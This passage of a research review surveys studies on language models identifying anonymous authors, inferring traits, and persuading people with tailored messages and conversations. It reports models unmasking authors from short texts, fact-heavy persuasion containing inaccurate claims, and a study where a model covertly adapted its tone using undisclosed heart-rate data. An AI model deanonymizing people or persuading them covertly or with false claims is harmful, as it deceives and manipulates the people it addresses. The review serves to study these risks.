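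The newest models can sometimes identify an author without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Iyyer, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 was given a single text at a time. It correctly named the author of 55% of 15,000 unpublished reviews from a machine-learning conference and gave the correct username for 69% of comments by very active Redditors. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes Claude Opus 4.7 identifying an author from 125 unpublished words. Accuracy in Iyyer's tests depended on how much of the author's writing was in the model's training data. Ruth, with a couple of years of posts on a small town forum, is presumably much safer than a professional writer or someone who posts on Reddit every day.

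How often a writer can be identified also depends on the kind of text. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports attempts to link anonymous chatbot conversations to their writers. With a setting that accepted one in ten false matches, the researchers linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of people in a collection of coding conversations, but for only about 10% in a general collection.

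Average accuracy understates how much these results matter for intimidation. A blackmailer with thousands of possible targets can skip the model's low-confidence guesses and check a name or employer before writing. Personality guesses can't be checked this way, and *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (Piastra and Catellani, 2025) found that ChatGPT 4 had trouble recognizing when a text was a poor basis for judging someone. Linking can also help a persuader, mainly by supplying more posts to read.

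### Altering posts as a defence

Removing names, places and dates from posts only partly prevents these inferences. When Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial tool that does this, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool worked best where people had stated a fact outright. It can delete "Melbourne" but isn't designed to delete "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with the city.

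Wen and Li found something similar with identities. They masked names in a sample of interviews whose subjects the models could identify, and for 85.3% of the interviews, at least one model still identified the subject. That overstates the danger a little, because a real sender wouldn't know which model was right. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better than masking names and halved the models' average accuracy. But few people would want to lie in their own posts on a forum where their neighbours know them.

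Rewriting text to prevent these inferences has had mixed results. In *Beyond PII* (2025), rewrites by ChatGPT stopped the inference in 50% of texts. Rescriber, a tool designed to replace explicit personal details, did so in 24% with one method and 12% with another. A rewrite can fail by leaving in the revealing words. For example, one participant reworded a sentence about a degree but kept "MBA", which still revealed the writer's education.

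Khan and colleagues looked for those words by tracing each correct guess back to the posts that led to it, typically about 3% of a person's history. In a test on 30 Reddit users whose age or sex the system had guessed correctly, deleting those posts reduced its accuracy from 100% to 73%, while deleting the same number at random reduced it to 88%. Targeted deletion helped more, but in most cases the remaining posts still contained enough clues for a correct guess.

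Other researchers are training models specifically to do the rewriting. The model in *GRASP* (2026) is trained both to guess private facts from a text and to disguise them. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) describes a method that protects an account's posts as a group, because clues to the author's identity accumulate across them.

Most of these defences would do little against a persuader. They are designed to hide who someone is while keeping what they meant, and GRASP's training rewards rewrites that preserve the meaning. A perfectly anonymized version of Ruth's post about the high street would hide her age and town but still show that she wants the bus to stop outside the chemist.

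## Experiments with single messages tailored to stated traits

A tailored message can fail because the model inferred the reader's traits incorrectly, or because tailoring to the correct traits didn't help. Researchers can study the second possibility by asking people about themselves in a questionnaire, giving the answers to a model and having it write one message. These answers are about as accurate as any information a sender could get, but the experiments have produced conflicting results on whether tailoring works.

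Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that language models can make messages more persuasive by tailoring them to a reader's traits. They ran seven experiments with 1,788 participants in total, some of whom took part twice. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote adverts for iPhones, trainers and a weekend in Rome, as well as appeals to exercise more and to act on climate change. They tailored each message to one trait, such as extraversion or a strong concern with fairness. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce effects that large.

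In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) similarly found that people rated political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts suited their own level of openness. The researchers had a language model score how much real political adverts from Facebook would appeal to people high in openness, according to Tech Policy Press' *Study suggests we should worry about political microtargeting powered by generative AI*. Participants rated how persuasive the adverts were and then took a personality test.

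Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no such advantage. They built a web application that fed people's answers about their demographics and politics to GPT-4, which wrote each person a message on the spot about one of four political issues. In a randomized experiment with 8,587 people, the tailored messages raised support for the position they argued for by 4.83 percentage points and the untargeted ones raised it by 6.20, so the gain from tailoring was −1.37 points. If tailoring made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 23% of the time (p = .226). Assuming an ordinary two-sided test, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about −3.6 to +0.8 points, so a gain of much more than a point looks unlikely.

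In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 argue with 1,862 Americans about immigration and with another 1,819 about teachers' political views in the classroom, always against the person's initial position. Some people read a generic message, and others one that drew on demographic and political answers they had just given. Both kinds moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points compared with a control group. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference between the two kinds of about 1.5 to 2 points, but could easily have missed a one-point difference.

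Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between models and human persuaders. The meta-analysis can't show how much tailoring adds, because it included only studies that compared a model with people. Only one of its 12 estimates involved personalization, and that one came from a study of conversations rather than single messages. Hölbling and colleagues list personalization first among the subjects that need more research.

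The studies on each side of the dispute also differ in what they compared and what they measured.

| Study | Traits used | Tailored message compared with | Outcome | Advantage for tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz, Teeny and colleagues, first six experiments | Personality, moral values, politics | A message for a different trait | Mostly ratings, also stated willingness to pay | Usually |
| Matz, Teeny and colleagues, seventh experiment | Personality | A generic advert | Ratings and stated willingness to pay | For one product of two |
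| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | An advert that suited the reader less | Ratings | Yes |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | A generic message | Support for a policy position | No |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics and politics | A generic message | Attitude change | No clear one |

### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

Most of the favourable evidence comes from comparing a message that suits the reader with one written for somebody else, so part of the advantage may arise because a badly matched message is less persuasive than a generic one. In the older experiments on motivational matching, matched messages had a much smaller advantage over generic messages than over conflicting ones.

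Matz and colleagues did include generic messages in their seventh experiment. They invited back people whose personality scores they already had, and 297 took part. GPT-3.5 wrote each person two adverts, one for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike trainers, based on whichever of three traits was most extreme in that person. GPT-3.5 also wrote the generic adverts, but without a description of the reader.

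People whose first Rome advert was the tailored version rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw the other version first, and said they would spend $117 more on the trip. When the researchers compared each person's responses to both versions, the differences fell to 0.24 points and $58. The differences for the trainers were smaller and could have been due to chance. A weekend in Rome can be about museums, nightlife or a well-planned itinerary, so the model had more to adapt than it did with trainers.

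A sender who knows nothing about the reader can still ask a model for the most persuasive message possible, or write several and test them. The generic Rome adverts came from a prompt that asked only for a short advert, and the researchers picked one of five at random for each person. Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored messages with a stronger baseline. Margetts said their results highlight the persuasiveness of GPT's untargeted "best message" on an issue (University of Oxford, 2024).

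Writing a good generic message also doesn't seem to require a very large model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested 720 messages on ten political issues, written by 24 models of very different sizes, and found that each increase in size added less persuasiveness. If generic messages are nearing the limit of how persuasive they can be while models keep getting better at using information about people, the gain from tailoring could grow. None of the experiments in this section tailored messages with a model newer than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, so they can't show whether that has happened.

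The strength of the generic message could plausibly explain why the studies disagree, but none of them tested this directly. A direct test would require an experiment in which any participant could receive a tailored message, a hastily written generic one or a carefully chosen generic one.

### Ratings and changed minds

Another possibility is that tailoring makes messages more appealing without making them more effective. Matz and colleagues' own results partly support this. In their sixth experiment, 320 people each saw one iPhone advert and one speech about climate change. Matching had standardized effects on ratings of 0.25 for the phone and 0.23 for the speech. Its effects on how much people said they would pay or donate were only 0.04 and 0.08, too small to tell apart from zero.

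The Rome result counts against a strong version of this explanation, because the tailored advert raised both ratings and the amount people said they would spend. But nobody had to pay for the trip, so people may well have named a higher price just because they enjoyed the advert.

This explanation is also hard to separate from the previous one. The studies that relied on ratings mostly compared matched messages with mismatched ones, while both studies that measured political attitudes compared them with generic ones. A researcher could separate the two explanations by measuring both ratings and attitude change in the same people, using matched, mismatched and generic messages.

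### What models do with a list of traits

GPT-4's tailored messages may have been no more persuasive than its generic ones because the argument hardly changed. Argyle and colleagues converted every message into numbers representing its meaning and plotted the results. The generic and tailored messages formed separate clusters, so GPT-4 clearly used the information it was given. The researchers then had a model summarize each message's main argument in one sentence, and plotted the summaries. But the clusters of summaries overlapped, so the tailored messages made roughly the same case in different words.

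The advantage of up to 70% in Tappin and colleagues' advert experiments suggests that knowing a little about people can help more than this. A similar improvement on Argyle and colleagues' generic messages would have added roughly 2 to 3 points, which they would probably have detected. But Tappin and colleagues knew from earlier tests which adverts worked on whom, whereas GPT-4 had to predict what would convince a person of a certain age and party. The researchers point out in the University of Oxford's announcement that even the leading models of the time couldn't always reproduce the opinions of narrow demographic groups.

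Giving a model more traits doesn't necessarily improve the message. Matz and colleagues had intended to give ChatGPT each person's whole personality profile, but in trials it wrote one sentence for the reader's openness, another for their extraversion and a third for their conscientiousness, without combining them into a picture of one person. They therefore went back to tailoring each message to a single trait.

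Tailoring a message to even one trait can cause a model to stray from the message's subject. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) had a late-2023 version of GPT-4 write pairs of messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination. One message in each pair suited people high in openness or conscientiousness, and the other suited people low in the same trait. In the first of three experiments, 189 Chinese adults said which message in each pair was more persuasive, which made them feel more positive and which made them more likely to act. Of the four pairs, only the vaccine messages based on conscientiousness showed a matching effect, in which people respond better to the message that suits their personality.

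A possible reason is that the smartwatch message for open people called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about what it does, while the version for down-to-earth people covered health data, calls and payments, which are the usual reasons to buy one. In the second experiment, with 219 new participants, the researchers required both versions to cover the same practical features. Matching effects then appeared in nearly every comparison, and most were between about a third and just under half of a standard deviation.

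This suggests that some disappointing results come from badly written tailored messages, and that better instructions or better models could improve those messages. An invitation to Ruth could make the same mistake by including so much about old radios that it leaves out when the workshop opens. But Xu and colleagues compared matched messages with mismatched ones and didn't include a generic message, so we don't know whether their better-written messages would have beaten one.

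### Topics and shared preferences

The evidence as a whole doesn't fit very well with the simplest explanation of the disagreement, that tailoring works for products and fails in politics. Simchon and colleagues found their advantage with political adverts. Matz and colleagues found that liberals preferred climate speeches about care and fairness, while conservatives leaned more towards speeches about loyalty, authority and purity. For products, tailoring clearly helped with Rome but not with trainers.

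Xu and colleagues' third experiment suggests that it matters more whether nearly everyone prefers the same style for a topic. They showed 210 people messages about photography workshops, collectible toys in surprise boxes, a music festival, disaster relief and bottled water. GPT-4 again wrote each pair of messages around the same core features. Matching effects appeared in 16 of 18 comparisons, with sizes from 0.27 to 0.68 standard deviations.

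But most people also shared certain preferences, whatever their personality. They favoured the extraverted advert for the music festival by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations, measured from the point of no preference, and the warm, agreeable appeal for disaster relief by about half a standard deviation. In the second experiment, participants had favoured the conscientious message about flu vaccination by a similar amount.

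These figures suggest that even the less extraverted half of the sample preferred the extraverted festival advert, which is a problem for tailoring. If the more and less extraverted halves differed by 0.68 standard deviations, the largest gap for any topic in this third experiment, the less extraverted half would sit about 0.34 below the overall average. That average was at least 0.65 in favour of the extraverted advert, so the less extraverted half would still have preferred it by 0.3 or more. The same arithmetic gives a smaller preference in the same direction for disaster relief and vaccination.

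On average, the less extraverted half of participants also preferred the lively festival advert, so a sender who gave them the quiet one would have chosen the less popular message, even with perfect knowledge of their personality. The study would still report a matching effect, because they liked the lively advert less than the more extraverted half did. Some strongly introverted people may have preferred the quiet advert, since the less extraverted half includes many people near the middle. Tailoring has more to offer for products like bottled water, where neither style was more popular overall.

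Generic messages may also do well. A model asked to advertise a music festival will probably write something lively without any information about the reader. Most readers want that style, and describing someone as reserved could lead the model away from it.

### Donation appeals with real money

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) compared generic, personalized and falsely personalized messages, and gave participants real money to donate. Their two experiments in the United States had final samples of 658 and 642 people.

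Participants first stated their age, gender, politics and religiosity. The researchers used these answers to sort them into 24 groups, such as religious, right-leaning men over 55. Everyone then saw six short posts on one page, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. GPT-4.5 had written three and people had written the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one suited the reader's group and one suited a group with the opposite traits, which for those men might be young, left-leaning women with no religion. Participants had a bonus of ten cents to keep or divide among the charities. They also rated how persuasive each post was and could mark it "like", "neutral" or "dislike".

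In the first experiment, personalized appeals did not increase donations compared with generic ones. Among the model's posts, the difference was not statistically significant (p = .765).

The second experiment looked more promising. Across all posts, people gave an average of 13.7% of their bonus to the charity with the personalized appeal, 11.1% to the one with the generic appeal and 11.0% to the one with the falsely personalized appeal. Personalization raised donations by about a quarter of a cent, or more than a fifth, over the generic appeals. These figures combine posts by people and by the model, though. Among the model's posts alone, the advantage over generic appeals narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .059).

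Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalization worked better in the second experiment because the writers understood their readers. In the first experiment, 16 students and graduates trained in behavioural science wrote for all the groups. In the second, 164 members of the public wrote the human posts, and their personalized appeals were for people like themselves. This could explain a change in how well the human posts worked, but not a change in how well GPT-4.5's posts worked, because the researchers reused those from the first experiment. The change for GPT-4.5's posts probably comes from chance or from the other posts on the page. All six charities were competing for the same ten cents, so a weak human appeal could leave more money for the model's.

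False personalization had a clearer effect, at least on ratings. In the second experiment, people rated the model's falsely personalized posts 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness on average, compared with 4.94 for its generic posts and 4.93 for its correctly personalized ones. The first experiment found the same pattern. People were also less likely to "like" the falsely personalized posts. Human writers' posts got similar persuasiveness ratings whichever group they were for, perhaps because the writers made less obvious use of the description they were given.

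On these ratings, the model's falsely personalized posts scored about 0.4 points lower than its generic ones, and its correctly personalized posts scored no higher than the generic ones. But neither experiment found a clear difference in donations between the falsely personalized and generic posts. In the second, the correctly personalized posts raised more than the falsely personalized ones (p = .017). If ratings simply exaggerated the value of tailoring, they should have favoured the personalized posts over the generic ones at least as strongly as the donations did.

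Real mistakes would usually do less damage than the false profiles, which got every trait wrong at once. Someone guessing from Ruth's posts might think she was 50 or misjudge her politics, but would be unlikely to take her for a young man. The charity posts were also limited to 280 characters, which left little room to connect a charity with a reader's life.

Having the model write the appeal was the more dependable improvement. The model's posts received a larger share of the bonus than the human posts in both experiments: 14.2% compared with 12.7% in the first, and 13.3% compared with 10.5% in the second.

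### Advertising experiments

*LLM-Generated Ads*, an advertising study by Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), shows how easily an experiment can seem to find a benefit from tailoring. GPT-3.5 wrote one-line adverts for a fictional phone, one for people high in openness and one for people high in neuroticism. The researchers took matching human-written adverts from earlier work. Each of 400 people rated one advert. People high in openness gave the model's openness advert 4.14 out of 5, while other raters gave it 3.71. People high in neuroticism rated the neuroticism advert slightly lower than others did, though the difference could be due to chance.

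The openness result compares two groups of people reading the same advert. People who enjoy new things may be keener than others on any advert for a new phone. The experiment had no generic advert to test on open people, so it couldn't establish whether the wording helped.

In their second study, the researchers did not tailor the adverts. They used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 to write adverts based on general principles of persuasion, such as expert endorsement or popularity, and added AI-generated images. One of the researchers, who had no advertising training, picked the adverts to use. When 800 people each chose between a human-made advert and an AI-made one, 59.1% preferred the AI-made one. The tailored adverts in the first study had only tied with human writing, at 51.1% to 48.9%. The second study shows that a person with no expertise can get a strong generic advert from a model.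 It doesn't show that generic adverts beat tailored ones, because it also used much newer models and different pictures.

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild*, tested adverts on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom rather than in a survey. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to write adverts for a newspaper article, each aimed at women, men, people aged 18 to 24 or people aged 55 and over. Some versions changed the tone to suit the group, some introduced themes the model associated with it, and others emphasized parts of the article likely to interest it. They compared these with a generic advert and with the picture alone, counting likes, shares, comments and saves.

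None of the three approaches improved engagement overall. Among women, 27% engaged with the advert when its tone was adapted, compared with 21% for the generic text. But 26% engaged with the picture alone, so the generic text may have been poor. Among people aged 55 and over, adapting the tone seems to have reduced engagement, with 14% engaging compared with 19% for the generic text. Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people, so a difference of less than about 5 points between two versions could easily be chance.

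Meta's delivery system may have shown the versions to different kinds of people within the same group, as in the older Facebook experiments on personality. El Fraihi and colleagues acknowledge this and present the results as a test of how adverts perform on the platform, not of how they affect individuals.

They also showed the adverts to 800 people in a survey, so Meta's delivery system could not affect the comparison. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic advert as the most appealing, although it had done no better with those groups on Meta. Older adults most often preferred the version with added themes. When asked what other people their age would like, they most often chose the version with the adapted tone, which had done badly with their age group on Meta. People did not reliably predict which tailored message would work on others like them.

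Tailoring did affect who saw the adverts. In a separate test, Meta chose the audience from users of any age or gender. With the picture alone, 62.7% of the people reached were men. Adding text in a tone meant for women reduced that to 54.4%. Adapting the tone or adding themes for older people had the opposite of the intended effect, cutting their share of the audience from 14% to about 8%, apparently because the system had already classified the article as not for them. A campaign that writes specially for people like Ruth could therefore reach fewer of them, a problem that someone who emails her directly wouldn't have.

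## Experiments in which the model converses with the person

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can learn a person's objections during the conversation and respond to them. If Ruth objects to closing the high street because the bus will no longer stop outside the chemist, the chatbot can address that concern without having known about it beforehand. Researchers have tested whether a model gains much from also having information about the person before the conversation starts.

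### Timed debates with GPT-4

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reported early results from an online debating experiment. The finished version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 participants in the United States. Each person debated either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents, both human and GPT-4, were given the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

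Participants whose opponent was GPT-4 with their data had 81.2% higher odds of moving up the scale towards their opponent's side than participants whose opponent was a person without it (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). In other words, GPT-4 with the data was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties.

The gain from tailoring is much less certain. GPT-4's odds of persuading people were 48.7% higher with the data than without it, but the confidence interval ran from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = .07). By the same conversion, GPT-4 with the data would win about 60% of untied comparisons, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% (essentially no benefit) to 69% (a large one).

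The paper originally reported a p-value of .04 for this comparison and concluded that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that conclusion because of a calculation error and advises caution in attributing the model's success to personalization. The 81.2% and 64.4% figures remain valid, but they describe GPT-4's lead over human debaters.

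GPT-4 without the data had 21.9% higher odds of persuading people than human opponents did, and humans with the data did 15.7% worse than humans without it, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

The debates were also unusual because the software assigned sides at random, so many participants defended a position they didn't hold. In every condition except GPT-4 with the data, people tended to move towards the side they had argued for. Someone defending an assigned position reveals less about their real objections, which might make background information more useful than in an ordinary argument.

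### Three ways of using personal information

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) had enough participants to detect a much smaller gain. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Nineteen models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, argued for positions on 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their views on a 0 to 100 scale before and after, and the researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

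Before the conversation, everyone also explained their view in a text box. In the first experiment, the researchers added this explanation and the person's initial rating to the prompt in about half of the conversations, chosen at random. The experiment therefore tests the effect of giving the model a person's own writing, although people wrote this text for the researchers rather than for friends or a forum. The text is also more relevant than most old posts would be, because it addresses the exact issue under discussion.

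The explanation made little difference. In conversations about ten issues, it raised the effect by 0.06 percentage points for downloadable models that the researchers had trained for conversation, and lowered it by 0.06 points for models with their developers' own training. In a second round of conversations, about hundreds of issues, it added 0.62 points for GPT-4o (95% interval 0.23 to 1.01). The average of the three results, weighted by precision, is a gain of about 0.36 points.

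The other two methods used more information: the rating, the explanation and nine other items, such as age, party, ideology and how much the issue mattered to the person. For one method, the researchers trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with this information. For the other, they trained a reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn, the model talking to the person wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model picked one, with or without access to the personal information.

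Across all three methods, personal information added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. The interval excludes zero, so this is good evidence that tailoring works in conversation, but it increased the effect by only about 5%. No method in any of the experiments added more than 1 point.

The highest estimates, 0.89 and 0.94 points, came when the reward model chose among replies written by downloadable Llama models. This is close to the earlier formula, in which a sender picks from a fixed set of messages. With commercial models, personal information added 0.78 points to the reward model's result in one experiment and 0.35 in another, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' candidate replies were more alike, which would leave the reward model with less to choose from.

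The table compares the gain from personal information with the gains from other changes to the model or the message.

| Change | Extra attitude change |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information, all methods combined | 0.43 pp |
| Using a reward model to choose replies, commercial models | 0.63 pp |
| Training with ten times as much computing power (estimate) | 1.59 pp |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 pp |
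| Using a reward model to choose replies, downloadable models | 2.32 pp |
| Having a conversation with GPT-4o instead of reading its 200-word message | 2.94 pp |
| Using GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 pp |

A prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60 points, a 27% increase. Post-training, which means further training after a model has learned to predict text, sometimes made a bigger difference. With the reward model, the small Llama 3.1 8B went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

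The difference between tailoring and the other methods is smaller for commercial models, where the reward model added only 0.63 points. A sender can also combine methods. Someone who already has the best model and prompt might still want the extra 0.43 points from tailoring, particularly if the information is free.

### Facts as the source of persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of these differences to how much information the model gives. They had GPT-4o count the checkable factual claims in about 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Prompts that led to more claims tended to produce more attitude change (correlation .77). Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of attitude change. At that rate, the whole gain from personal information is about the same as the gain from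 one or two extra claims.

The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so differences between participants are unlikely to explain the correlation. But a prompt that asks for facts can also change a message's length, confidence and choice of argument. The interval around the correlation is very wide, from .09 to .99, because the researchers compared only eight prompts. Claim counts explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the experimental conditions, leaving more than half unexplained.

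The extra facts were also less reliable. Across all conversations, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of claims as more accurate than inaccurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims met that standard, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points under the same instructions.

The researchers then used machine learning to find the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt, training and use of personal information. Those conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of which were inaccurate.

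False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. A Llama model told to make up information was slightly less persuasive than one asked for real facts, though the difference could be chance. A model that has to produce many claims probably runs out of good ones. Still, this makes it harder to separate persuasion from manipulation. Ruth could check any single claim about traffic on the high street, but she would be getting two or three a minute.

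### Experts and a slowed-down model

Skilled humans might have an advantage over a model if personal knowledge were essential to persuasion, because they can read the person they are talking to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested several groups of human persuaders in text conversations with strangers. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are much newer than the models in the other conversation studies.

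In the experiments on political attitudes, every model had instructions to use information. Each group of humans moved people less than the models did.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

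The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. After the first experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their conversations. They improved by about 1 point, which could be due to chance, and still trailed the models by 4.1 points.

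The models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited how much and how fast they could write. The unrestricted models averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second. The restricted models averaged 55 words and took about 92 seconds to reply, similar to the debaters. The difference in persuasiveness between the restricted models and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to +1.6).

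The restriction cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, and their ratings of how well they felt understood by about 7. The drop in claims may therefore explain why the models lost their lead, and the same explanation could apply to the 2025 experiments.

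But the number of claims can't fully explain the results. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but did no better. Each additional claim may have less effect, or the debaters may have been better at choosing what to say to a particular person. The experiment also limited length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

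There is little sign, though, that attending to the individual persuaded people better than giving information. Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. People also seemed to be poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (r = .05).

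A fourth experiment used real money. People talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Claude was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, a strategy that can work without any knowledge of the donor.

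Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. If a 0.43-point gain from tailoring faded at the same rate as the models' overall effect, about 0.06 points would be left.

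This study didn't compare models that had personal information with models that lacked it, so it can't measure how much tailoring increases persuasion. But it shows that a model can beat expert persuaders by a wide margin without tailoring its strategy to the individual.

### Whether a conversation tailors itself

Personal information may add little to a conversation because people supply the most useful part themselves. Consistent with this, talking with GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments moved people 2.94 points more than reading its message, and the difference was 3.60 points for GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage in their smaller experiments. But a seven-turn conversation usually contains far more text than a 200-word message, so people could have moved further because the model answered their objections or just because it told them more.

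Two of the prompts in the 2025 experiments came closer to deliberate tailoring. One told the model to draw out the person's views before arguing, an approach human canvassers call deep canvassing. The other told it to connect the issue to the person's moral values. Compared with the basic prompt, the first reduced attitude change by 1.53 points and the second by 0.78. Both also led the models to give fewer facts. In the last of the three experiments, the models made 2.4 claims per conversation when they listened first and 21.8 when they concentrated on information. Listening may well have helped the models choose better arguments, but not enough to make up for making so few.

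There is a bigger problem with taking the small gain in conversation as evidence that the model already tailors its replies to what the person says. The gain was also close to zero in most of the experiments with single political messages, where people couldn't state their objections. If a list of demographics doesn't help a model write a message, we need no special explanation for why it doesn't help in a conversation.

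A better test would have some people read a message from the model and others converse with it. In each group, the model would see the person's written explanation for half of the people. If conversation makes the explanation redundant, the explanation should increase persuasion more in the message group than in the conversation group. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the effect of personal information only in conversations, so their results can't show whether this happens.

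Even if the model tailors its arguments during a conversation, it can only use what the person chooses to say. Ruth will probably bring up the bus, because it is her best argument. She might not mention that she is lonely, or that she mostly opposes the closure because she dislikes the councillor who proposed it, and she certainly won't volunteer that she once called in sick to go cycling. Information from elsewhere should add most when people have a reason to keep quiet, so political opinions on a survey are a fairly unpromising place to look for its effect. Experiments with people's posting histories come closer to testing this, since a history can contain things the person never mentions in the conversation.

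### Signals that people don't mention

*Sensed but Not Told*, from November 2026, tests a model's use of information that people couldn't have chosen to share. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had stated. In two of these conversations, the model received the measurements after every reply, along with instructions to guess the person's state and adjust its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through the session.

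In the first half, people rated the adapted conversations 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across the whole session, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position when sensing was on (also on a seven-point scale; 95% interval 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved at least one point towards the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it.

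A shift of 0.57 points would be about 9.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, with an interval from 1 to 18. That is more than 20 times the gain from personal information in the 2025 experiments. When a small experiment finds an effect, its estimate is often far too high, so the true effect is probably much smaller.

It's also unclear whether the measurements caused the effect. The model received the measurements and the instructions to adapt only when sensing was on, and telling a model to think about the listener's state might by itself change how it argues. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 92% with sensing off. People may have found direct statements more convincing than questions, regardless of their heart rate.

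A false-personalization condition, in which the model has the same instructions but receives somebody else's heart rate, would help to separate these explanations. If the model did just as well, the measurements would be irrelevant. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in almost all replies when a model had both the data and the instructions, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. This shows that the model used the data, but the test did not establish whether it interpreted them correctly.

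Learning about the sensing seemed to affect people's ratings more than their opinions. In the second half, people rated adapted conversations only 0.33 points more persuasive, while the researchers found no clear change in how sensing affected opinions. Everyone learned about the sensing at the same point, so tiredness or practice could have contributed to the lower ratings. But if the pattern is real, telling people about covert tailoring could make them think less of a message without reducing its effect on their opinions.

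The two conversation studies with the largest estimated gains from tailoring also kept the model's messages short. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and the headset study limited it to two sentences per reply. In the 2025 experiments, where the gain was tiny, models could fill a conversation with facts. Perhaps knowing the person matters more when the model has room for only one or two points. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since both studies were small and neither varied message length.

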